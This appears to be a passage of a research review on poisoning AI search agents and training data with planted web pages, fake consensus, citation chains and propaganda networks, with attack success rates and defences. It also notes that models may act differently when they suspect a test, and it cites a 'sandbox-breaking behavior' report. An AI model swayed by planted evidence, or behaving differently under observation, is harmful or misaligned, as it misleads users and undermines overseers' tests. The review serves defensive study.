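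A further test used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from a site with a record of false stories, with a small contradictory detail added to each pair. Models generally made more errors on these than on the synthetic documents. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that this is because both articles were written as news, which made them harder to tell apart than a newspaper report and an anonymous forum post. Attackers who plant harmless-looking items remove such differences on purpose, and Zhan and colleagues found that the plain style of a news agency misled agents most.

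### Telling a model to be careful

If models know more about sources than they use, an instruction might be enough to make them apply that knowledge. Chen and colleagues tried one based on guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers. The instruction ranked types of evidence in five tiers and required the agent to find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim and to treat all web content as potentially hostile.

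| Model | All attacks, before and after | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% → 24.6% | 72.7% → 54.5% | 65.9% → 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% → 12.9% | 34.1% → 13.6% | 61.4% → 45.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% → 6.1% | 29.5% → 6.8% | 45.5% → 25.0% |

The instruction cut MiniMax-M2.7's overall rate by about two-thirds but Gemini 3 Flash's by only about a fifth. In all three models, it helped less against citation chains than against synthetic consensus. An attacker with three pages can seem to satisfy a rule requiring two or three sources. A chain also includes an authoritative-looking page, which a model that ranks evidence would favour. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often the instruction made models reject genuine products.

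The rest of the software around the model can matter as much as the instruction. When Chen and colleagues ran the same three models inside OpenClaw's standard set-up, the success rate of a single forged authority fell from 23% to 11% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but rose from 27% to 59% for Gemini 3 Flash. They did not identify which component was responsible. A model's resistance in one product may therefore be a poor predictor of its resistance in another.

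An agent could also review its own answer before sending it. Chen and colleagues asked each model to rate, from 0 to 1, the credibility of its own answers on consumer technology, without telling it about the attack. They also had GPT-5.4-mini rate the same answers.

| Answers | Number | Rating by the model itself | Rating by GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not recommend the attacker's product | 669 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
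| Recommended it | 189 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

The models rated their misled answers twice as highly as the outside judge, GPT-5.4-mini, did. Their ratings still fell when they had been misled, so self-review has some value, but the judge's ratings were a much clearer warning. GPT-5.4-mini was one of the hardest models to mislead, and a more trusting judge might have rated the answers higher.

### Newer models

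SearchGEO's models date from late 2025 and the first half of 2026. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested some later models on HAE-GEO, their benchmark of shopping questions. Ten models searched a collection of 72,039 genuine pages and 770 planted ones, an average of five for each of 154 brands. The researchers presented the same false claims in three ways: some planted pages only asserted them, some worked them into a natural-looking guide or ranking, and some supported them with certificates, test reports and customer feedback. The number of planted pages stayed the same, so any difference in results came from their content.

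The table gives the share of runs in which the agent endorsed an invented brand, out of those in which it saw one.

| Model | Bare assertion | Apparent corroboration | Apparent corroboration, with a cautionary instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 31.7% | 23.4% |
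| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.1% | 64.5% | 48.1% |

Bi and colleagues counted even a remark that a brand was "worth considering", and used different questions and planted pages from SearchGEO's, so these figures are not evidence of a decline from Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.0%. But they do show that a near-zero rate on one benchmark doesn't guarantee that a developer's later and more capable models will be safe. Among the Qwen models, by contrast, the newer one had half the older one's rate under apparent corroboration, although it is far smaller.

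Turning on reasoning helped here too, lowering Kimi K3's rate across all three kinds of page from 48% to 38% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 50% to 34%.

The cautionary instruction raised the share of runs in which an agent obtained independent evidence about the brand from about 2% to 17%. Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely leads to correction, but judging by their counts, corrections seem to be rare because agents rarely check. Across all ten models, there were only 23 cases in which an agent that had already accepted an invented brand then found independent evidence about it, and the agent dropped the brand in 17 of them.

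The instruction to be cautious also had drawbacks. It increased the text each model processed by about a quarter on average, and by half for Claude Opus 4.8. Under attack, a judge model rated every model's answers as less useful with the instruction than without it. When there was no attack, the ten models averaged 1.42 out of 2 for usefulness both with and without the instruction. That is encouraging, but a general usefulness rating could miss an agent's refusal to mention a small, genuine brand.

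### Results for the models of late 2026

Developers' own safety reports concentrate on hidden commands, which recent models resist well. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that commands hidden in material GPT-5.6 Sol reads succeed 3.77% of the time on average. Yet Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol endorsed invented brands in about half of the HAE-GEO runs with apparent corroboration. The tests measure different things, but the contrast fits Chen and colleagues' argument that training a model to ignore planted instructions does not make it more sceptical of planted evidence.

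OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. The robustness chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safety rules), but has no section on false evidence in search results.

No test of many-source poisoning seems to be available for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The nearest evidence is from Shao and colleagues. The strongest models they tested weighed overlapping reports almost correctly once the models had information about how the reports overlapped. Future tests may also be harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may treat planted pages more warily than it would on the live web. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026)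 reports that Fable 5.2 and its sister model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

### Suspicion, knowledge and checking

If planted and honest items look the same, even an ideal reader can only discount them all. In the laptop example, 30% of honest reviewers complain about a faulty battery and 20% about a sound one. If a sceptical agent believes half of all reviews are planted complaints but can't tell which, it expects 65% of reviews to complain if the battery is faulty and 60% if it is sound. The likelihood ratio of a complaint therefore falls from 1.5 to 1.08, and ten complaints raise the probability of a fault from 10% to only 20%, instead of to 86.5%.

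Discounting the complaints protects the agent if an attacker wrote them, but leaves it far too confident in a faulty laptop if they came from ten real customers. More suspicion can't solve this problem, because it lowers the weight of true and false complaints equally.

Defenders of the sceptical model can reply that real attacks are rarely so perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed something odd about the planted results as a group, even though each looked ordinary. If three of ten pages praise a brand that the other seven never mention, a good reader should wonder why. But a successful new product would produce the same pattern in its first weeks, so the reader needs something besides the pages to tell it from an attack.

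A model could check sources against its prior knowledge, but this helps only on subjects it knows about. Li and colleagues tested TrustRAG, a defence with an optional second stage that settles conflicts using what the model already knows. Adding that stage reduced the attack success rate from 31% to 27%, but it also reduced correct answers without an attack from 30% to 22%. They used a small model that knew few of the answers, and a better-informed one would probably lose fewer correct answers. Even a well-informed model, however, would not know a company's accounts for last month from its training.

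The agent can instead check the claim against a source the attacker can't write to. Suppose an official recall database lists half of all laptops with faulty batteries and 1% of those with sound ones. If the sceptical agent finds the laptop listed there, its estimate rises from 20% to 93%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 11%. This single check is far more informative than the ten complaints, and its reliability doesn't depend on who wrote them. For a supplement launched last week or a residents' complaint about a local well, there may be no such record, in which case the agent can only report that it doesn't know.

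## Does the number of sources matter when exposure is equal?

If agreement among sources misleads an agent, a fixed amount of planted text should persuade it more when the text seems to come from several unrelated publishers than from one. The number of publishers should make no difference if the effect depends only on where the text is placed.

Most experiments can't separate these predictions, because adding a source also adds text. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, ten planted articles moved forecasts more than one article did, but they also took up more of the context. On the web, an agent also comes across planted content more often when it is on several pages than when it is on one.

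### Distinct pages and copies of one page

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test on a search agent. They used Gemini 3 Flash, the model their planted pages had misled most often, and replaced one, two or three of its ten search results. When the planted results were different kinds of page that recommended an invented product without citing one another, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Success also rose with the number of pages when they cited one another in a chain. When every planted result was a copy of one institutional-looking page, the success rate stayed roughly flat as copies were added.

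Three copies fill as many search results as three distinct pages, so the contrast favours the agreement view. But the copies and the distinct pages came from different types of attack. The copied page relied on forged authority, and a single page of that type misled Gemini 3 Flash 27% of the time in the main test, compared with 39% in this test for a single page from the consensus attack. So some of the gap existed even with a single page, and agreement between pages can't explain that part. The distinct pages also differed in publisher, format and wording at once, so the test can't show which of these mattered.

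Nor does the rise to 77% prove that the pages reinforced one another. If each page had a separate 39% chance of persuading the model, the chance that at least one of three succeeded would be:

1 − (1 − 0.39)³ ≈ 0.77

The same formula gives 63% for two pages, somewhat above the measured 55%. On this reading, each distinct page gives the attack another chance to succeed, while a copy adds none. But some questions are probably easier to attack than others. If so, separate chances would add up to less than 77%, and agreement among the pages might account for the rest.

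Chen and colleagues also moved the three planted pages to the top, middle or bottom of the results. Synthetic consensus succeeded 77%, 64% and 77% of the time, and citation chains 69%, 64% and 65%. Neither set of differences was statistically significant, but with at most 44 questions per position, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The test also varied only the order of results the agent had already received. On the live web, an agent may never open a page that ranks low.

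### Changing the outlet but not the text

Metales and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of the number of publishers from the effect of the text itself. In their experiment on false claims about invented people, they showed models three identical reports, attributed either to one outlet or to three.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 64% |
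| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% |

The middle two rows contain the same report the same number of times. Naming three outlets instead of one raised acceptance by 71 percentage points for Llama 3.2 and 28 for phi4. Repeating the report under one name had already raised phi4's acceptance by 41 points. Neither change significantly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance, but it accepted every claim once the wording varied.

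No test used three wordings from one outlet, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's result could mean that varied wording persuades the model by itself, or that it does so only when the reports seem to come from different places. The models also saw no honest reports that contradicted the claim, so the poison share was always 100%.

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) compares the effect of repeating a wrong answer with the effect of adding speakers who assert it, on questions the model first answered correctly. Two small open models answered multiple-choice questions, read one or more lines asserting a wrong answer, and then answered again. The lines were either identical and unattributed, or each came from a different named speaker. The table shows how many correct answers the models abandoned.

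| Lines asserting the wrong answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same line, no speaker | 92% | 83% | 81% | 75% |
| Different named speakers | 51% | 67% | 69% | 63% |

Hu and Qu conclude that an echoed statement can rival a real majority. But the gap between the two rows is widest with a single line, before anything is repeated, so it must come from naming a speaker. Within each row, the pattern resembles the one Chen and colleagues found. Repeating the line never helped, while a second speaker added 16 points. Further speakers added almost nothing, and six speakers did worse than three.

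### One hostile account or four

*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) held exposure equal in a simulated social network. Each trial had 12 agents with assigned personalities and opinions on a policy question, such as whether platforms should label AI-generated content. Over six rounds, the agents wrote short posts, voted on one another's posts and updated their opinions on a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support).

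From the second round on, every agent saw four posts by other agents and one by an attacker. The attacker used either one account or four accounts whose posts rotated among the agents. Either way, the attacker's posts got 60 views per trial, from 12 agents in five rounds.

Usman and Williamson registered their analysis in advance and ran 448 trials, 224 of which compared the two attacks. The table shows how much further four accounts moved the average opinion towards the attacker's side than one account did.

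| Models | Extra movement with four accounts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Four core models (3 to 8 billion parameters) | +0.057 | −0.009 to 0.125 |
| Three larger models (9 to 14 billion) | −0.040 | −0.113 to 0.035 |

Both intervals include zero, and the two estimates have opposite signs. To call an advantage general, Usman and Williamson had also required a positive difference on at least two-thirds of the topics. The difference was positive on two of the four topics for the core models and on only one for the larger models. In one of the larger models, Qwen 3.5 9B, four accounts did significantly worse than one.

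A large advantage is unlikely in this setting, because even the upper end of the core interval is only an eighth of one step on the opinion scale. However, the comparison doesn't show how far either attack moved the agents. If one hostile post among five has little effect on these models, the number of accounts behind it can't matter much. Each of the four accounts also wrote its own version of the argument, so even a clear advantage could have come from the extra wordings rather than the extra accounts.

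### Why the results need not conflict

In the simulated network, no agent saw two hostile accounts agree in the same feed. One post in five was poisoned whether the attacker had one account or four. An agent could see posts from several of the accounts over five rounds, but it could notice that they agreed only by connecting a new post with one from an earlier round. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, received all three planted pages in one list of results.

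The agreement view predicts an advantage only when the model can see the agreement, so the null result from the network is consistent with it. The result does count against the idea that a campaign becomes more persuasive merely by using more accounts. If readers see its posts one at a time, and no more often than before, the extra accounts seem to add little.

A search agent's situation is closer to Gemini 3 Flash's, because retrieval gathers pages on the same subject and puts them side by side. Chen and colleagues' result is therefore the more relevant one for research agents, even though it comes from one model and a less tightly controlled comparison. Other differences between the studies could also explain the results. Gemini 3 Flash was choosing an unfamiliar product, while the agents in the network started with assigned opinions on public policy, and nobody has run both designs on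 the same models.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive test would vary the number of publishers, the variety of arguments and the poison share separately. One workable design gives the model 20 passages of equal length per question and changes only the planted ones:

| What changes | Settings | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent publishers | One or four | The planted text, word for word |
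| Arguments | One argument in different wordings, or four different arguments | The conclusion and the number of passages |
| Poison share | 4 or 8 of the 20 passages | The total length of the context |

These settings combine into eight attacks. Each combination of poison share and number of publishers would also have a placebo that replaces the planted passages with neutral ones on the same subject, which makes 12 conditions in all. We need the placebo because answers can change just because a model reads more text. In Hu and Qu's main experiment, a plain request to double-check led models to abandon 10% of their correct answers, and adding six lines of neutral reminders raised that to 20%.

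The questions should be about invented people and companies, so that the model can't answer from memory, and the honest passages should contain enough evidence to answer correctly. Each question should keep the same false claim in every condition; otherwise the effect of a different claim could be mistaken for an effect of the sources. In more than ten million trials with 12 models, Kawada and Kellis (*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, 2026) found that models accept a proposed answer more readily if they already considered it likely. Kawada and Kellis also found that the order of successive messages matters, so the order of passages should be random.

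On some questions, the added passages should support the truth. If the test used only false claims, a model that ignores the number of publishers would appear to have good judgement because it would resist a false consensus, even though it would also miss real corroboration.

The test needs many more questions than Chen and colleagues used. With success rates near 50%, about 400 questions per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. With 44 questions, the difference would have to be about 30 points for the same chance of detection. Using the same questions in every condition would somewhat reduce the number needed.

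The experiment could also vary whether the same four planted passages arrive together or one at a time in successive searches. If passages from four publishers are more effective than passages from one only when they arrive together, that would support the explanation for why the two existing studies differ.

### What each result would mean for defence

If four publishers persuade the model more than one publisher does with identical text, defenders should focus on identifying who published each page and treat all pages from one publisher as a single source. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* proves that comparing texts would not be enough.

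Telling the model to count each source once takes less work, but it can backfire. Shao and colleagues tried this in their test with overlapping reports. When reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction on all 744 problems, and their average squared error rose by 0.044 because they discarded useful evidence. For Claude Haiku 5.5, which tends to double count, the error fell by 0.030 when the reports merely repeated their source but rose by 0.030 when they erred independently.

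If the variety of arguments matters and the number of publishers doesn't, merging pages by publisher would leave much of the attack intact, since one long page can contain four arguments. Detectors that look for similar passages would also be less effective, because different arguments for the same conclusion are less alike than rewordings of one argument. The agent would have to check the arguments against sources the attacker can't edit.

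If only the share of poisoned material matters, the agent could limit how much of its context any one site supplies and look for additional honest pages on the question. Training might also help when the extra text only repeats a claim. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer the same way whether a statement appeared once or twice, and added an instruction to consider credibility. In one test, this cut the effect of repetition by 79%, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for a government source over an unnamed one.

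Four passages might also be no more effective than one, whoever publishes them and whatever they argue. Counting sources would then be largely wasted effort. It would matter more to keep planted text off frequently retrieved pages and to train models not to accept a claim from a single unverified page. Testing this would require an extra condition with only one planted passage.

The answer may well differ between models. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang and colleagues found that giving reports separate origins shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but the newer GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol always followed the source with the better track record. A defence based on counting publishers could therefore help one model and do almost nothing for its successor, so developers would have to repeat the experiment with each new release.

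## Do such campaigns work outside the laboratory?

Most laboratory tests start with the planted passages already in the model's prompt or in the collection it searches. On the live web, an attacker first has to get search engines to index the pages and rank them well. Russian propagandists and marketing firms have been trying to do this for several years. Their publications are fairly easy to document, but it is much harder to show that they changed what AI systems say, because nobody can observe what a chatbot would have answered without the campaign.

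Text on a web page can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. A chatbot with web search may retrieve the page while answering a question. Or a developer may collect the page as training data, and a later model may then repeat its claims without searching.

### The Pravda network

The best-studied campaign is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites separate from the older site Pravda.ru. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network launched in April 2022. The French government agency Viginum exposed it in 2024 and traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites only republish Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, so one claim appears on many outlets that seem independent. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit,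 counted an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or roughly 3.6 million a year.

Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. One of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the content was probably meant for AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a round table there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

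This is good evidence of an attempt but little evidence of success. Propagandists also have reasons to overstate their influence, such as justifying their budgets.

### Two audits of the same network

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It wrote three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a prompt worded as if the claim were true, and a prompt meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round its safety rules. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of their answers.

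Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a far lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Claims or questions | 15 claims, three prompts each | 13 questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Style of prompt | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral |
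| Counted as misinformation | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | Confirming the claim |
| Answers with misinformation | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers citing the network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The prompts could explain much of the gap. NewsGuard gave only one overall figure for its three styles of prompt, and a chatbot that repeated the false claim in response to every malicious prompt and no others would score 33.3%. NewsGuard's examples show that the other styles worked too. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", a question about Donald Trump's social network. Four accepted a staged video as real when asked neutrally whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump. Alyukov and colleagues used both topics but changed the first question to "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which makes it easier for a chatbot to answer no.

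The scoring rules also differ. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard mixed up repeating a claim with flagging it as disinformation. Under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that identifies the claim as misinformation does count as a refutation, but one that repeats the claim with only a word of caution counts as a failure. The later study uses a more lenient rule. About ten of its answers presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports" without confirming the claim. None of these counted as support, though they could leave a reader unsure whether a made-up event had happened.

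The two audits' results are much closer on how often chatbots cited the network. In the later study, 28 of the 34 answers that cited it came from Microsoft's Copilot, while ChatGPT and Gemini never did. Yet Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim. Most of these confirmations therefore can't be traced to a Pravda page, and may have come from other websites, training data or the model's own errors.

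Both samples provide less evidence than their size suggests, because each covers only about a dozen claims. The 416 answers consist of 32 answers to each of 13 questions. Three of the chatbots changed their verdict on a repeated question only 3% to 4% of the time, so repeating a question added little new information. Both results depend on which claims were chosen, and neither is an estimate of how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda.

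### Gaps in coverage or deliberate grooming

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids. Three of their questions were about widely covered claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited the network. It was cited in 20 of the 160 answers to questions that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, including one about 13 Pentagon-run laboratories in Armenia. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

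NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi had already argued that propagandists exploit these gaps on purpose. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a fabricated report that a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. The name had been associated only with an obscure 19th-century emigrant, so the story had no competing coverage, and several chatbots repeated it.

Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids but doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately instead of concentrating on neglected topics. This argument is not very strong, because an operator who can't predict what people will ask can publish on everything, and among millions of articles some will be the only ones on their subject. An article in Riddle, an online publication about Russia, also finds the two audits compatible, because propaganda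 has the best chance of succeeding on obscure topics.

One chatbot supported the effigy story by citing a Pravda article of 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its results on 6 March in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Two weeks is far too short for a developer to collect an article, train a model on it and release the model, so the chatbot must have found the page by searching. NewsGuard also suggests that the Pravda network saturates training data, but its clearest examples involve retrieval.

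Some chatbots search the web without showing their sources, so an answer without citations did not necessarily come from the chatbot's training. A better test, which neither audit reported, would ask the same questions with web search switched on and off.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since alongside the audit it launched a service to protect AI models from foreign influence operations. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but it is a reason to want the full set of prompts and the results for each style.

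### Audits since then

Later audits support the idea that results depend heavily on which questions researchers choose. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), analysed 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from four chatbots in five languages. About 18% cited sources attributed to the Russian state, but the full set had only two links to the Pravda network. Wording again affected the results, with state-attributed sources cited in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted questions, and 24% of answers to requests for evidence to support a fixed opinion.

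NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 experiment with NewsGuard. Researchers put 30 questions about 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots and checked ordinary search results for the same questions. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the falsehood was true. The chatbots refuted the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. Search engines failed to challenge the falsehoods more often than the chatbots did. A search counted as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story. AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the ordinary links.

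The refutation rate was higher than the 48% in NewsGuard's 2025 audit, but this does not show that chatbots improved, because the newer test used different claims and no malicious prompts. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many answers counted as failures gave users helpful context. The comparison with search engines partly answers that objection, since they were tested on the same questions. But it isn't a true control, because chatbots and search engines both draw on a web that contains the propaganda.

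Three months later, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) got a very different result by looking only at data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Russian state-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered, such as the claim that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
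|---|---|---|
| Answers about contested or false claims | 128 | 128 |
| Repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Presented it as true, among answers that repeated it | 28% | 48% |
| Flagged or contradicted it, among answers that repeated it | 60% | 20% |

The headline figure of 70% includes answers that repeat a claim in order to question it. Multiplying the rows gives the share of all answers that presented the claim as true, which was about 20% for Claude and about 34% for Mistral. Both error rates are serious, but the questions were selected because honest coverage was missing. By contrast, NewsGuard had already fact-checked every falsehood in NPR's experiment. This difference fits the data-void explanation, although the models, questions and scoring also differed.

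In another 2026 investigation, the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models to study the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian influence operation. According to *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026), a summary by one of the report's co-authors, 16.6% of the answers served the operation's aim and another 30.9% discussed its claims without warning about the source. *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that 52% openly refuted the claims. The answers cited the operation's material through 437 different links across a group of related sites, which Miller describes as one source made to look like many.

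Miller also notes that 98% of the operation's pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, and treats this as preparation for AI retrieval. Many ordinary websites do the same by default, so the figure means little without a comparison with other sites. *Haversack of RAG*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects more broadly. It accepts that chatbots may go along with made-up stories when asked leading questions, but doesn't accept that this shows Russia built the sites to manipulate AI.

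The Pravda network itself still seems to appear only occasionally in chatbot answers. *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech news article from Centrum.cz, reports on an analysis by the German broadcaster NDR. The network's German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, yet chatbots cited the network for only two of NDR's 30 questions. With so few questions, the underlying rate could be from about 1% to 22%.

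All these audits start from claims or sources that someone has already linked to a propaganda campaign. A successful campaign made of harmless-looking items might never be identified, and the audits would then miss it. They measure how chatbots handle exposed campaigns, which are probably easier to handle because models can find fact-checks and operators can block known domains.

### What happens when a domain is blocked

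A blocklist can keep known sites out of an agent's context without changing its conclusion. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 pairs of answers. The listed sites appeared in 30 answers without the list and in one with it. Ten answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Sadeghi describes a similar pattern in NewsGuard's May 2025 audit. Some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites, but the models still repeated Russian falsehoods and cited other propaganda sites.

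The network's material also spreads through pages that no blocklist would include. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, found Pravda links among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that X users add to posts. ISD's *Link by link* found that roughly 900 sites, including major news outlets, had linked to Pravda articles within a year. In a reviewed sample, just over 80% of the citations treated the network as credible. An agent that ignores Pravda can still find its claims on a site it has reason to trust.

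### Influence for sale

Companies also sell generative engine optimization to clients who want to appear in AI answers. Miller counts more than 50 such companies and quotes a projection that the market will grow from about $1 billion in 2025 to more than $17 billion by 2034. Much of this work is legitimate, such as making accurate product information easier for software to read, but the same skills can make an invented expert source look authoritative.

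Clients' spending shows only that they expect results. Guerra and colleagues' experiment on the live web remains better evidence of an effect than any market forecast, because they invented the claims themselves and so could trace an answer back to their own page. They found no measurable benefit from the writing features associated with AI citations.

Propaganda contractors use similar sales language. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian news report, summarizes Bloomberg's analysis of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian firm. One plan, for Germany, called for about 200,000 web pages and at least 100 edits a month to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. Another proposed a Russian-friendly imitation of Wikipedia in Armenia, less than two months before an election. Bloomberg found three similar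 sites, which their hosting company later blocked.

The documents leave little doubt about the firm's aims, but they are plans and proposals. A contractor's promise to train six AI platforms is not evidence that any platform changed its answers.

Platforms have responded partly by correcting individual failures. After NPR shared its failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped generating AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. Such corrections don't prevent failures on new false stories. They also make an audit harder to repeat, because platforms may later give special treatment to the questions that exposed a weakness.

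### From a web comment to a training set

To poison a model's training data, planted text must survive much more processing. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment on somebody else's website would reach a training set. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous collection of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

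Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the chances of passing three stages:

chance of inclusion = 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

Graf and colleagues first measured the share of 181,857 archived pages on which they detected comments. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of such pages, to avoid posting anything on a live site. Software that extracts readable text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Finally, they applied the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training set. Rules on features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the pages that were left, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three.

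Pages with their original comments survived filtering at a similar rate, 7.2%. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so whether a planted comment survives depends mostly on the article above it. Graf and colleagues also tested a further step in which a model rewrites the training text. This removed garbled attack strings but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims, which looked like ordinary opinions.

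The 0.13% figure applies to pages picked at random from the crawl. For an attacker who visits only pages with comments, the chance rises to about 4%. Spam filters and moderators on live sites would lower it, but Graf and colleagues did not test them. Other developers may also filter their data differently from the way Dolma 3 was filtered.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provides field evidence for part of this route. Its audit of Common Crawl found content from the Pravda network in the archive and signs that models had absorbed some of it. Reaching the archive is only an early step, because a developer may still filter the pages out, and a few retained pages may have no noticeable effect.

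### How much planted text changes a model

Graf and colleagues draw on a finding by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) that, regardless of the size of a model or its training set, about 250 poisoned documents can give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Getting 250 documents into a training set would take attempts on about 190,000 random pages at a success rate of 0.13%, or about 6,300 pages with comments at a rate of 4%.

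The Centrum.cz article overstates the same finding by presenting it as proof that 250 documents are enough to get a piece of information into a model. A rare trigger probably has little competition in the training data, much like a claim in a data void, whereas an opinion about a well-known company competes with everything else in that data about the company.

To test opinions, Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%. Tuning, a later stage of training that teaches the model to follow instructions, contained no planted text.

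| Model | No planted text | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, before tuning | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| 65 million parameters, after tuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, before tuning | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, after tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

Before tuning, tiny amounts of planted text had clear effects. After tuning, the largest model kept a shift of only two or three percentage points, which could be chance because there were just 20 test statements for each pair of companies. These planted passages looked like chat transcripts. When the researchers removed the question-and-answer labels to make the text read more naturally, the effect on the largest model after tuning disappeared.

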